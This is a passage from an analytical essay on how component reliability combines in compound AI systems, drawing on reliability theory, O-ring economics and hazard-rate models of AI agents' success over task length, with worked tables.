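So strong design can make up for weak parts only if the parts are good enough and their errors are independent. The theory also assumes that every component has the same constant error rate whatever its inputs, which von Neumann called unrealistic. This assumption fits poorly when some subtasks are beyond a model's ability, since all copies of the model fail on the same ones. It is more plausible when the steps are small and well within the model's ability. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025)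 uses voting this way, at each minimal step of a long task instead of on finished answers.

### System design against a larger model

The best-known argument for substitution in AI comes from a 2024 article by Zaharia and colleagues, who argued that developers could often gain more from a better system than from a better model. In their hypothetical example, a model solves 30% of programming contest problems, and tripling its training budget might raise this to 35%. A system that sampled many solutions from the original model and tested each one might reach 80%.

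Those numbers are illustrative, but the article also cites real systems. Google's AlphaCode 2 generated up to a million programs for a problem, then filtered and scored them, and did as well as the 85th percentile of human contestants. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Google's Gemini scored 83.7% with a standard prompt and 90.0% when a program sampled 32 reasoned answers and took the most common one if enough of them agreed. The higher score isn't due to redundancy alone, because those prompts also asked for reasoning. AlphaCode 2 had the further advantage of a good checker, because it could run the programs it generated.

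AlphaGeometry, another of the article's examples, delegated deduction to a symbolic engine. A language model proposed additional lines and points for a geometry problem, and the engine worked out what followed from them. The language model's tendency to make mistakes in long deductions therefore did no harm.

### Routing around a failed part

*Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (Prasad, 2026) describes how Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for customer service and other business agents, handles components that stop responding. A "circuit breaker" monitors each component. If one fails or times out, the orchestrator receives an error message it can interpret and tries another way to finish the task. For example, if the tool that runs database queries is down, the orchestrator can try to reason from text instead. Salesforce's agents stayed available more than 95% of the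 time during partial outages.

This is standby redundancy with a different kind of part as the spare, and the switch works because crashes and timeouts are easy to detect. A query that runs normally but returns the wrong customer's records would not trip the breaker. Availability also measures only whether the agent responds, and an answer pieced together from text may be worse than one from the database. Prasad's advice to put graceful degradation ahead of peak performance seems reasonable for a customer service agent, where a worse answer is often better than none, but it would be bad advice for a system that calculates drug doses.

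### Giving each subtask to the best model for it

*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) studies which model should do each delegated task, using ten language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. It considers static systems, in which the number of modules, the order of the calls and the model assigned to each module are fixed in advance.

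The experiments used three designs. In "self-refine", one module writes an answer, another criticises it and a third revises it. In "multi-agent debate", three modules propose answers and three more debate them. In "locate-solve", one module finds the right question in a long table and the other answers it.

Ten models and six modules give a million possible assignments, so the researchers built a search method called LLMSelector. It starts with a random assignment, tries every model in one module and keeps the one that does that module's job best. It repeats this module by module until changing any single one brings no improvement. Another language model, the "diagnoser", judges each module's work by reading the modules' outputs together with the correct final answer and deciding whether that module caused a mistake. LLMSelector runs this search separately for each training question and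 adopts the assignment that comes out best most often.

| Design | Task | Best single model throughout | LLMSelector | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-refine | LiveCodeBench: predict a program's output | 89% | 95% | 6 |
| Self-refine | CommonGenHard: write a paragraph using 20–30 given concepts | 75% | 84% | 9 |
| Debate | SimpleQA: short factual questions | 21% | 28% | 7 |
| Debate | FEVER: check a claim | 65% | 70% | 5 |
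| Locate-solve | TableArithmetic | 30% | 100% | 70 |
| Locate-solve | TableBias | 44% | 100% | 56 |

Chen and colleagues summarise these results as gains of 5–70%. That range is misleading without the table, because both of the very large gains come from synthetic tasks. On the four established benchmarks the gains were between 5 and 9 points, which is still useful for a change that requires no training. (They print 11 points for CommonGenHard, but the scores differ by 9.)

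TableArithmetic shows most clearly where such gains come from. Each problem is a table of 100 numbered questions, such as "What is 48 + (10.9 > 10.11)?", where a true comparison counts as 1. The system is given a number and has to find the question with that number and answer it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right question but treated 10.9 as smaller than 10.11, so it scored 0% when it did both steps. Gemini 1.5 Pro could answer every question correctly but usually picked the wrong one from the table, so it scored 30%. When Claude found the question and Gemini answered it, the system scored 100%.

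Better instructions can sometimes substitute for a better model. DSPy, a tool that optimises prompts automatically, raised GPT-4o's score on CommonGenHard from 44% to 71% without changing the model. On the two table tasks, GPT-4o's score stayed at 0%.

More recent work suggests that when one model is good at nearly everything, delegation mostly saves money. In *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model*, Cai, Xian and colleagues (2026) chose both the prompt and the model for each role from a pool of five models. Averaged over five benchmarks, their mixed team scored 70.4, compared with 69.8 for a team that used the strongest model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in every role, and it cost 85% less to run. But a single DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent with an optimised prompt scored 68.3 for about the same cost as the mixed team, so dividing the work among roles and models added about two points. Their method often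 assigned summarising and formatting to a small model and reasoning to a larger one. *Dr. MAS* (2026) likewise reports that a search system kept nearly all of its performance when only its verifier used the larger of two models. Xu and colleagues also found, with their simulated software team, that a weak model does little harm in an undemanding role.

Scores on whole tasks are a poor guide to these assignments. *You're Hired* (2026) compared ways of choosing models for a team, using four methods of combining them and three benchmarks. Teams of the models with the best individual scores did worse than the single best model in nine of the twelve comparisons, though some of the differences were small. On TableArithmetic, choosing models by their individual scores would have excluded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored zero on its own but was half of the perfect pair.

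### When a better part makes the system worse

LLMSelector improves one module at a time, which is safe only if a better module never hurts the whole. Chen and colleagues state this as three assumptions:

- The system's performance never falls when a module's performance rises.
- The ranking of models for a module is the same whatever models the other modules use.
- Putting a better model in one module never lowers the performance of another module.

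If these conditions hold, and each training question has a single best assignment, LLMSelector provably finds the best overall assignment for the training questions after visiting each module once. The researchers acknowledge that the second and third conditions are "not always satisfied in practice", but argue that the method still works well in experiments.

One of the researchers' own examples seems to break the second condition. In a self-refine system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a wrong answer and, as critic, missed the mistake, while GPT-4o caught it. The researchers observe that Claude as critic tends to agree with what it wrote. If so, Claude may be a good critic of other models but a bad one of itself, and there is no fixed ranking of critics.

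The third condition can also fail. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) finds that when one machine-learning model passes its output to another, improving the first can make the final result worse. For example, the improved output may require a more complicated second model, which is harder to learn from the same limited data. Cai and colleagues measured a related effect. When they let each role keep the update that looked best locally, without a step to coordinate the roles, the average score fell from 70.4 to 68.5 at almost the same cost. Developers should therefore test a replacement in the whole system, even when it is clearly better at its own task.

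### Removing a weak link is different from tolerating one

The product rule fully explains the perfect score on TableArithmetic, so the result is consistent with the weakest-link view. Claude's success rates on the two steps were 100% and 0%, and Gemini's were 30% and 100%. Multiplying the rates gives 0% for Claude alone, 30% for Gemini alone, and 100% when Claude does the first step and Gemini the second. LLMSelector changed which model did each step, but the system remained a series, in which both steps must succeed.

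With the small model GPT-4o mini at both steps, replacing the model at only one step brought no improvement because the other step still failed. The two replacements were, in economic terms, complements. A search that used only final scores got stuck there. LLMSelector got past this point because its diagnoser detected that Claude had located the right question even though the final answer was still wrong.

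Redundancy reduces the damage when one part fails. If one of three voting models, each with a reliability of 0.9, stops giving correct answers, the vote's success rate falls from 97% to 81%. By contrast, if Gemini stops solving correctly in the locate-solve system, the success rate falls from 100% to zero. Claude can't make up for the failure because it gets the comparison wrong, and a static system can't pass the question to a third model.

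## The amplification view: better parts make each other more valuable

On the amplification view, a good part is most valuable in a system that is already good. This view generalises from cases like the locate-solve system, where a better model at one step helped only if the other step also had a better model.

### Supermodularity

Economists call this property supermodularity. For two parts, each of which can be at a low level (L) or a high level (H), a composition rule f is supermodular if

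f(H, H) − f(L, H) ≥ f(H, L) − f(L, L).

The difference between the two sides is the interaction defined earlier, so the condition is that the interaction is never negative. In a system with more than two parts, the condition must hold for every pair, whatever the levels of the other parts.

*The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) used this idea to explain why manufacturers were changing so many things at once. Mass producers were giving way to flexible firms that made many products, stressed quality, responded quickly to the market, and used advanced equipment and new forms of organisation. If these changes are complements, a fall in the price of programmable machines, for example, makes the other changes more worthwhile, so firms tend to adopt them together. *Complementarities and Systems*, also by Milgrom and Roberts, interpreted the organisation of the Japanese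 economy in similar terms.

Their method doesn't require smooth functions or diminishing returns. It therefore suits composite AI systems, where a developer picks from a short list of models and can't adjust the choice in small increments.

In the O-ring function, a part's importance on Birnbaum's measure is the product of the other parts' reliabilities. Improving any of the others raises that product, so the function is supermodular. The table shows how much reliability a series system of ten parts loses if its tenth part goes from always working to never working, and how much it gains from a small improvement in that part.

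| Reliability of each of the other nine parts | Loss if the tenth part stops working | Gain from raising the tenth part by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 points | 0.01 points |
| 0.8 | 13.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 0.9 | 38.7 points | 1.9 points |
| 0.99 | 91.4 points | 4.6 points |

The great harm from a bad part and the great benefit from a good one therefore come from the same number. Both effects are small in a poor system, because the system would probably fail anyway.

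Amplification can occur without accelerating returns, though the two are easy to confuse. Returns accelerate when all ten parts improve together, since a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts the system's success rate from 11% to 35%, and a further rise to 1.0 lifts it to 100%. But Kremer points out that if output is a small enough power of the product of qualities, each general improvement adds less than the one before, even though the parts still make each other more valuable. Which case applies has to be determined empirically, and the answer presumably differs between industries. A developer who sees diminishing returns from better models can't conclude that the parts have stopped amplifying each other.

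### Where to put the best model

Supermodularity also determines which parts belong together. Suppose a developer has two strong models with a reliability of 0.9 and two weak ones with a reliability of 0.5, and uses them to run two systems with two parts each. The table gives the expected number of successes when each system attempts one task.

| Arrangement | Strong with strong, weak with weak | One strong and one weak in each system |
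|---|---|---|
| Series | 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 | 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 |
| Parallel | 0.99 + 0.75 = 1.74 | 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90 |

Putting the strong models together is better in series, and separating them is better in parallel. The difference is 0.16 in both rows. For reliabilities a and b, it is always (a − b)², the amount by which a² + b² exceeds 2ab. For models at 0.90 and 0.85, it would be only 0.0025, so matching matters little when the available models are close in quality.

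The series row corresponds to Kremer's matching result. A firm with excellent people in every job but one gains the most from hiring an excellent person for the last job, so it outbids other firms. Kremer's examples include Charlie Parker and Dizzy Gillespie, jazz musicians who worked together. The parallel row corresponds to Kremer's case of a backup pilot, where it is best to pair the most skilled people with the least skilled.

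A developer can run copies of the best model in every role, whereas a musician can play in only one band at a time. Matching therefore matters only when price, speed or usage limits restrict calls to that model. The developer should then use it throughout one series system before starting on another, but spread it out among systems that use redundancy. This assumes that a success is worth the same in either system. A hospital group, for example, would probably not accept success rates of 81% at one site and 25% at another to get a better total.

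It also assumes that the roles are equally demanding. Kremer mentions an orchestra whose output depends more on the violinist than on the cellist. The second-best musician might then be most useful as the cellist in the best orchestra or as the violinist in the second-best. The same choice can arise with models if, for example, each system needs four correct decisions from its orchestrator and one correct prediction from its specialist, all independent. Putting both strong models in one system gives 0.59 + 0.03 = 0.62 expected successes. Making each the orchestrator of a separate system gives 0.33 + 0.33 = 0.66.

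Some work doesn't require matching workers by skill. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* proposes that an economy contains both O-ring jobs and "foolproof" ones, in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker. Sorting a large pile of documents may be foolproof for AI models if a second cheap model can redo whatever the first gets wrong. A strong model would save some calls there but contribute more in a task with a long series of steps.

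### Automation that frees a worker's time

When one of the parts is a person, better machines can also improve that person's work. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) consider a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends more time on the others and does them better. They call this the "focus" mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can take more care over strategy.

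A simplified job with three tasks illustrates the effect. The quality of each task equals the share of the day the worker spends on it, and a machine can do any task at a quality of 0.9.

| Tasks automated | Quality of each remaining task | Output | Gain from the last machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.037 | – |
| One | 0.50 | 0.225 | 0.188 |
| Two | 1.00 | 0.810 | 0.585 |

The second machine adds three times as much as the first. If each costs 0.3 units of output, a firm would lose money by buying one but make money by buying both, so a firm that tried them one at a time would reject both. As the price fell gradually, the firm would go straight from no machines to two at about 0.39. Gans and Goldfarb call this bundled adoption and find that it can happen even when the quality of automation improves smoothly.

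A machine that does a task worse than the worker can still raise output, which a task-by-task comparison of the two would not show. If a free machine did one task at a quality of 0.25, compared with the worker's 0.33, output would rise from 0.037 to 0.063, because the worker would do the other two tasks better.

Once two tasks are automated, an improvement in the worker's last task is worth about seven times as much as before, because it multiplies much better work. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation, and that forecasts based on the average share of tasks exposed to AI overstate job losses when tasks are complements. Gans adds that the effect on wages is harder to predict once a firm could credibly automate the whole job.

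*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study that fits this account. Firms with higher average exposure to AI demanded less labour, while exposure concentrated in a few tasks could raise demand as workers moved to the remaining ones. But workers with spare time would probably move to other tasks even if the qualities of the tasks didn't multiply. Gans asks for data on how workers spend their time before and after automation and how well they do the remaining tasks, which would test the account more directly.

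### Chains of steps done by AI

The focus mechanism depends on a worker's attention. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, derive similar results from the cost of checking AI's work. In their model, a firm must complete a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and a person checks the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, with a person checking only the output of the last one. They call such a run an "AI chain". If the check fails, AI attempts the whole chain again. For a chain of k steps with success rates q₁ to qₖ, and a final check that takes time t, the expected human time is

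t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ).

Adding an AI step to the chain makes failure more likely but requires no extra check. Giving that step to a person splits the chain, and the steps before it then need their own check or have to be done by hand.

| Step | Time to do it by hand | Time to check AI's work once | AI's success rate | Cheaper choice for this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | Person (25.0 against 26.3) |
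| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | Person (6.0 against 11.7) |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI (4.4 against 8.0) |

Economists would normally assign steps by comparative advantage, giving a person the first two and AI the third, which takes 35.4 units of time. A single chain of all three steps takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units, even though it needs nearly four attempts on average. Most of the saving comes from step 1, which AI does reliably but a person takes a long time to do or check. Step 2 is in the chain only because it connects step 1 to step 3. Without step 1, the firm should leave step 2 to a person, since chaining the last two steps would take 14.8 units instead of 10.4.

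The same model explains why gains from better AI can be uneven. Demirer and colleagues write a step's success rate as αᵈ, where α is the AI's general quality and d is the step's difficulty. In another example, they keep only steps 2 and 3, with difficulties of 11 and 1, and the cheapest arrangement changes as α rises.

| AI quality (α) | Cheapest arrangement | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | No AI | 14.0 |
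| 0.60 | AI does the easy step | 12.7 |
| 0.80 | AI does the easy step | 11.0 |
| 0.90 | AI does the easy step | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | AI does both steps in a chain | 7.4 |
| 1.00 | AI does both steps in a chain | 4.0 |

When AI quality is below 0.5, improving it saves the firm nothing. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, each improvement saves less than the last, because the firm uses the AI for a single step that already works fairly well. Above about 0.92, the firm switches to a chain and the savings grow sharply. Someone extrapolating from the period before the switch would have expected progress to level off.

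The order of the steps matters too. In a third example, two steps are easy for AI and two are hard. If they alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 units of time. If the easy steps are next to each other, AI does both in a chain and the total falls to 24.2.

Demirer and colleagues looked for these patterns in records of which tasks people use Anthropic's AI models for. The steps done by AI tended to follow one another directly. AI was more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it also did the neighbouring steps, and workflows with scattered AI-suitable steps used AI for a smaller share of their work. For most occupations, the researchers had to use a language model to put the tasks in order, but they found the same patterns in business processes whose steps practitioners had ordered. This is reasonable support for the model, though neighbouring steps may also share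 features that make AI useful for all of them, such as data that is already digital.

The calculation assumes that retries are independent. If AI cannot do step 2 in 70% of cases, retrying won't help in those cases, and a person has to take over. The calculation also assumes that the final check catches every earlier mistake. Demirer and colleagues assume that a report takes the same effort to check whether AI wrote only the text or also ran the analysis behind it. That seems optimistic, since a clear report can rest on the wrong data. Still, in their example, each check could take up to about 9 units instead of 4 before the chain took more than the 35.4 units of the comparative-advantage plan.

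### What carries over from firms to software

Supermodularity and the matching result depend only on how the parts combine, so they apply to software as well as to firms. Bundled adoption also applies to software if the parts are complements and each change takes work, such as the engineering needed to connect a new tool. Developers who test upgrades separately should therefore also test some of them together, especially when they affect steps in series.

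The focus mechanism mostly doesn't carry over to AI systems. A language model that answers each request separately doesn't get better at diagnosis because another model has taken over scheduling. A partial equivalent exists when a system has a fixed computation budget or a limit on how much text a model can process at once, because delegating one subtask then leaves more capacity for the others. But developers can usually buy more computation, so this constraint is less strict than the limit on a worker's time. The results about wages have no counterpart in software.

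The argument for chains also applies to fully automated systems, but in a changed form. Demirer and colleagues count only human time and treat the AI's work as free, as it would be under a flat subscription. In a fully automated system, running a step and checking it both cost money. Suppose that AI does all three steps in the example above, that each step costs the same to run, and that each check costs the same. Checking each step separately and repeating only the failed ones takes an average of 5.5 runs and 5.5 checks. Checking only at the end takes 11.7 runs but only 3.9 checks. The chain is therefore cheaper only if a check costs more than about four times as much as running a step. An expert's review may well cost that much, but an automatic test that takes a second probably won't, so frequent checks usually make sense for software with good tests.

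### When every part is already good

One objection to the amplification view is that it predicts the highest return per point of improvement when the parts have little room to improve. In a series system, improving one part by a point helps more as the other parts get better, but fewer points remain to be gained. For n equal parts with reliability q, making one part perfect raises the system's reliability by (1 − q)qⁿ⁻¹. With ten parts, this is 0.1 percentage points at q = 0.5, 3.9 at 0.9 and 0.9 at 0.99. The gain is largest at q = (n − 1)/n, which is 0.9 for ten parts, and falls after that.

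The objection is correct for a task of fixed length, but the peak moves as the task gets longer. Parts that are nearly perfect for a short task can be mediocre for a long one. With 100 parts, the peak is at a reliability of 0.99 per part, where the system still fails 63% of the time.

Kremer's model allows firms to choose the length of the task. Let B(n) be the value of output per task when a product requires n tasks and all go perfectly, and suppose that more complex products are worth more per task, though with diminishing gains. The best choice of n then satisfies

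−log q = B′(n) / B(n),

where B′(n) is the rate at which B rises with n. As quality improves, firms choose more complex products, which is Kremer's explanation for why rich countries make aircraft and poor ones make textiles.

For example, if B grows with the square root of n, the best length is n = −1/(2 log q). This is about 5 tasks at a quality of 0.9, 50 at 0.99 and 500 at 0.999. About 61% of attempts succeed in every case, so the success rate alone doesn't show that better parts raise the value of the system's output.

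This answers the objection only to the extent that longer work is worth more. It probably is in software engineering or scientific research, where a system that can finish a whole project is worth more than one that can only finish pieces of it. But a system that tells customers when a shop opens doesn't need 500 steps, and once it is right 99.9% of the time, better parts can add very little.

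## Do the failure rates of successive steps multiply?

Kremer's formula for the best length of a product assumes that every added task lowers the chance of success by the same factor. If AI systems behave this way, even very reliable ones will fail at long enough tasks. Most of the debate over whether they do relies on data from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR had agents attempt 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning, and measured or estimated how long each task takes a person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time.

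### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate. A hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far, and here a step is a minute of the time a person would need. If any failed subtask ends the attempt, success falls exponentially with the length of the task:

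S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h),

where t is the task's length and h is the agent's 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

This is the series rule, with each minute of work as one part. An agent with a half-life of one hour gets through each minute of work 98.9% of the time, and multiplying that rate across sixty minutes gives a 50% chance of completing the hour.

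The model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for a higher success rate. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considers close enough given the noise in the data. For 99% success, the model predicts a horizon of 51 seconds.

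Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. These fitted some agents better than METR's own curves and others worse, and did about as well overall with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord compared the fits only by eye and called the result suggestive.

The results for people did not fit the constant-hazard model. People succeeded about half of the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Ord gives the model's prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, which comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles. Under the model, each doubling squares the success rate, so the correct prediction is 0.4%, and people depart from the model much further than the paper indicates. Ord suggests that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the curve may combine results from people of different ability.

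### Two other curves for the same data

In early 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ).

Here s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard rate is constant when k = 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Hamilton estimated k at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models.

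In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a post from February 2026, Ord accepted that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". Ord was persuaded because the extra parameter in the fitted curve, k, was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Newer models had lower hazard rates throughout a task, but k had hardly changed. A low k would explain why Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon and an unremarkable 80% horizon, but its estimated k was similar to that of other models. Ord suspects this discrepancy is noise.

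Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, starts from a different observation, that a longer task is more likely to contain an especially hard subtask. The Bradley–Terry model is a standard way to predict contests such as chess games from the players' ratings, and Hilton treats a task's length as its rating. Suppose that the task draws n random numbers and the agent draws m from the same distribution, and that the agent succeeds if it has the highest number of all. Each of the n + m numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of success is m/(m + n). If n is proportional to the task's length, this becomes

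S(t) = 1/(1 + t/h).

In this model, success depends only on the hardest subtask, so it is a version of the minimum rule. Doubling the task's length halves the odds of success. A constant hazard rate gives the product rule, under which doubling the length squares the probability of success. If the success rate starts at 90%, the two rules give almost the same result, 82% and 81%. If it starts at 10%, they give 5% and 1%.

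METR's curve, 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), has the same form but with an adjustable slope β, which Hilton predicts should be about 1. The fitted values for 14 AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, and errors in the measured task lengths would tend to push them below 1. The value for people was 0.56, which is harder to explain by such errors. Hilton accepts that both models are incomplete, since agents can recover from small errors and can also fail at subtasks other than the hardest. Ord replied that it would be more natural to multiply the success rates of subtasks of varying difficulty, and that the constant-hazard model is a null hypothesis that better models should eventually beat.

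The table compares the three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Curve | 6-minute task | 2-hour task | 4-hour task | Longest task at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 93% | 25% | 6% | 52 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 84% | 35% | 20% | 3 seconds |
| Hilton's curve | 91% | 33% | 20% | 36 seconds |

The last two curves are nearly the same for long tasks, but the task length at which the agent is 99% reliable differs between them by a factor of 12. Ord gives a factor of 20 for METR's fitted curves. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord finds the Weibull slightly more plausible, so nobody knows how long a task current agents can do with the reliability much real work needs.

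### Why an average can show a decline that no task has

Every point on these curves is an average over many tasks, and the long tasks are different tasks from the short ones. This alone can make a constant hazard rate look like a falling one. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy, with a 10% chance that the agent fails in each hour, and half are hard, with a 70% chance.

| Length of task | Success, easy kind | Success, hard kind | Average success | Apparent failure rate in the last hour |
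|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 9% | 45% | 25% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 3% | 38% | 16% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 1% | 33% | 12% |

The agent's failure rate stays constant within each task, and nearly all of the successes at four hours come from the easy tasks. Anyone looking only at the averages would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

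Ord had warned of this effect in a footnote to the 2025 paper, and Zhao works out how much it matters. Zhao assumes that the hazard rate on every task follows the same curve, scaled by that task's difficulty, and that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length. Under these assumptions, a Weibull fit to the averages gives only a lower limit for the shape parameter within a task. A fitted value of 0.6 is compatible with a true value of 0.6, 1 or 2, so the hazard rate within tasks could be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazard rates and varied their difficulty, the fitted shape parameter was 0.53.

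The same argument removes much of the conflict between Ord's first model and Hilton's. If each task has a constant hazard rate, and those rates are exponentially distributed across tasks, the average success rate is exactly 1/(1 + t/h). The data could therefore follow Hilton's curve even if agents failed at a constant rate within each task.

### What repeated runs add

Running each task more than once shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty, which average success rates don't. In the example above, two separate runs of a one-hour task both succeed 81% of the time for the easy kind and 9% for the hard kind, or 45% on average. If every task were equally difficult, with a 60% success rate, both runs would succeed 36% of the time. The extra 9 percentage points come from the differences between tasks.

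The figure of 45% is also the average success rate for a single run of a two-hour task. This is no coincidence, because under a constant hazard rate two one-hour runs carry the same risk as one two-hour run. If the hazard rate falls during a task, the second hour of a long run is safer than the first hour of a new one, so pairs of short runs succeed together less often than single runs of twice the length. If the rate rises, they succeed together more often. Zhao writes the relation as

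S₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t),

where S₂(t) is the chance that two runs of a task of length t both succeed.

METR had run most of its tasks several times, so Zhao could apply this test to two releases of its data. No version of the main analysis gave clear evidence of a falling hazard rate, but several gave evidence of a rising one for models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. In the older release, there was evidence of a rising rate for all five such models (GPT-5's estimated k was about 3.7). In the newer release, there was such evidence for nine of ten models, but for none of the ten when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with real people.

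The test also requires runs of the same task to be independent. If a server fault spoils a whole batch, its runs will fail together, which will look like a rising hazard rate. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches. All five models in the older release still showed a rising rate, as did three of the five in the newer release for which there were enough data.

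Records of where each run went wrong also need careful interpretation. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and locate the first error that led to each failure. The median position of that error was 18% of the way through the run. This doesn't show that agents are at most risk early on, because even with a constant failure rate of 10% per step, half of the 20-step runs that go wrong will have done so by step 6. Errors also make runs longer, so the first error falls earlier as a share of the whole run. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80.

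### The same steps inside a longer task

Even repeated runs can't show how risk changes during a task unless we also assume that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. METR's data can't confirm this, because each task has only one length. A rising hazard rate in those data could mean that risk grows while an agent works, or that longer tasks are harder from the start. Zhao proves that if the data fit one explanation, no analysis of final results alone can rule out the other.

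Zhao therefore built each task in two lengths. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to compute a chain of values, at each step multiplying the previous value by a number from one list and adding a number from another. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. The model attempted each of 100 problems eight times at each length.

The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when it continued to 48. Zhao's figures imply that at most 22% of the longer runs were correct at the end, whereas the product rule, which squares the 87% from the shorter task, predicts 76%. The prediction was too high because the early steps were harder in the longer task and because, on at least some problems, errors came faster in the second half.

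In a replication, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the increase for this model, though they added only 144 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads). When Zhao doubled the task from 48 steps to 96 for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, its success rate on the first 48 steps fell by 32 percentage points. The longer lists accounted for about half of that fall.

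These are small models doing arithmetic, and longer agent tasks may not show the same effect. *seqBench* (2025), a test of sequential reasoning, provides some support. An error at an early step, such as step 5, was much more likely in an 80-step problem than in a 20-step one, which also contradicts a fixed failure rate per step.

A developer may be able to restore a constant failure rate by splitting a long task into shorter ones. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, with the correct starting value, its failure rate returned to about the level of a short task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* gives every step to a separate call of the model. The error rate per step stayed about the same as disks were added to the puzzle and the number of moves multiplied. This works only if each call receives a correct starting point, which in Zhao's experiment came from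 the answer key.

### Steps that depend on one another

Hazard rates are conditional, since they count only the runs that have not yet failed. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that conditional success rates always multiply. The chance of completing three steps is the chance of completing the first, times the chance of completing the second given success on the first, times the chance of completing the third given success on both. This is true by definition, whether or not the steps are independent. But a developer who has tested each part separately knows only the overall rates, and multiplying those can give the wrong chance of completing all the steps.

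For two steps with overall success rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between success on one step and success on the other. When both rates are 0.9, this is 0.81 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation | Chance that both steps succeed |
|---|---|
| −0.11 (the lowest possible) | 80% |
| 0 (independent) | 81% |
| 0.5 | 85.5% |
| 1 | 90% |

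At a correlation of 1, the chain succeeds as often as its weakest step. This is the minimum rule, the best case for parts in series. The gap between independence and this best case is small for two steps but grows quickly as steps are added. Ten steps with success rates of 0.9 all succeed 35% of the time if they are independent and 90% of the time if their failures coincide completely. When the rates are unequal, the steps reach the best case at a lower correlation. The search tool and the specialist model from the enzyme example, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.3, would reach their maximum of 30% at a correlation of only 0.22.

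Lin and colleagues measured this dependence in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent carries out chores. Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes of up to 50 steps across 134 games. The researchers counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal, according to the simulation's planning program.

| Number of steps | Product of the steps' overall success rates | Measured share with every step correct |
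|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 62% |
| 50 | 14% | 27% |

The simple product was too low, and at 50 steps it was only half the true figure. Part of the gap probably arises because games differ in difficulty, and every step in an easy game is more likely to succeed. When Lin and colleagues compared repeated plays of the same game, the correlation between a step and the steps before it fell from 0.08 to 0.04. The correlation also depended heavily on the definition of a correct step. It was 0.40 within games when a correct step had to bring the agent closer to its goal. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed clear dependence between steps under the stricter definitions but not under the lenient one. None of these figures measures how often agents finished their chores, because an agent can finish a chore after a wrong step or run out of time without making one.

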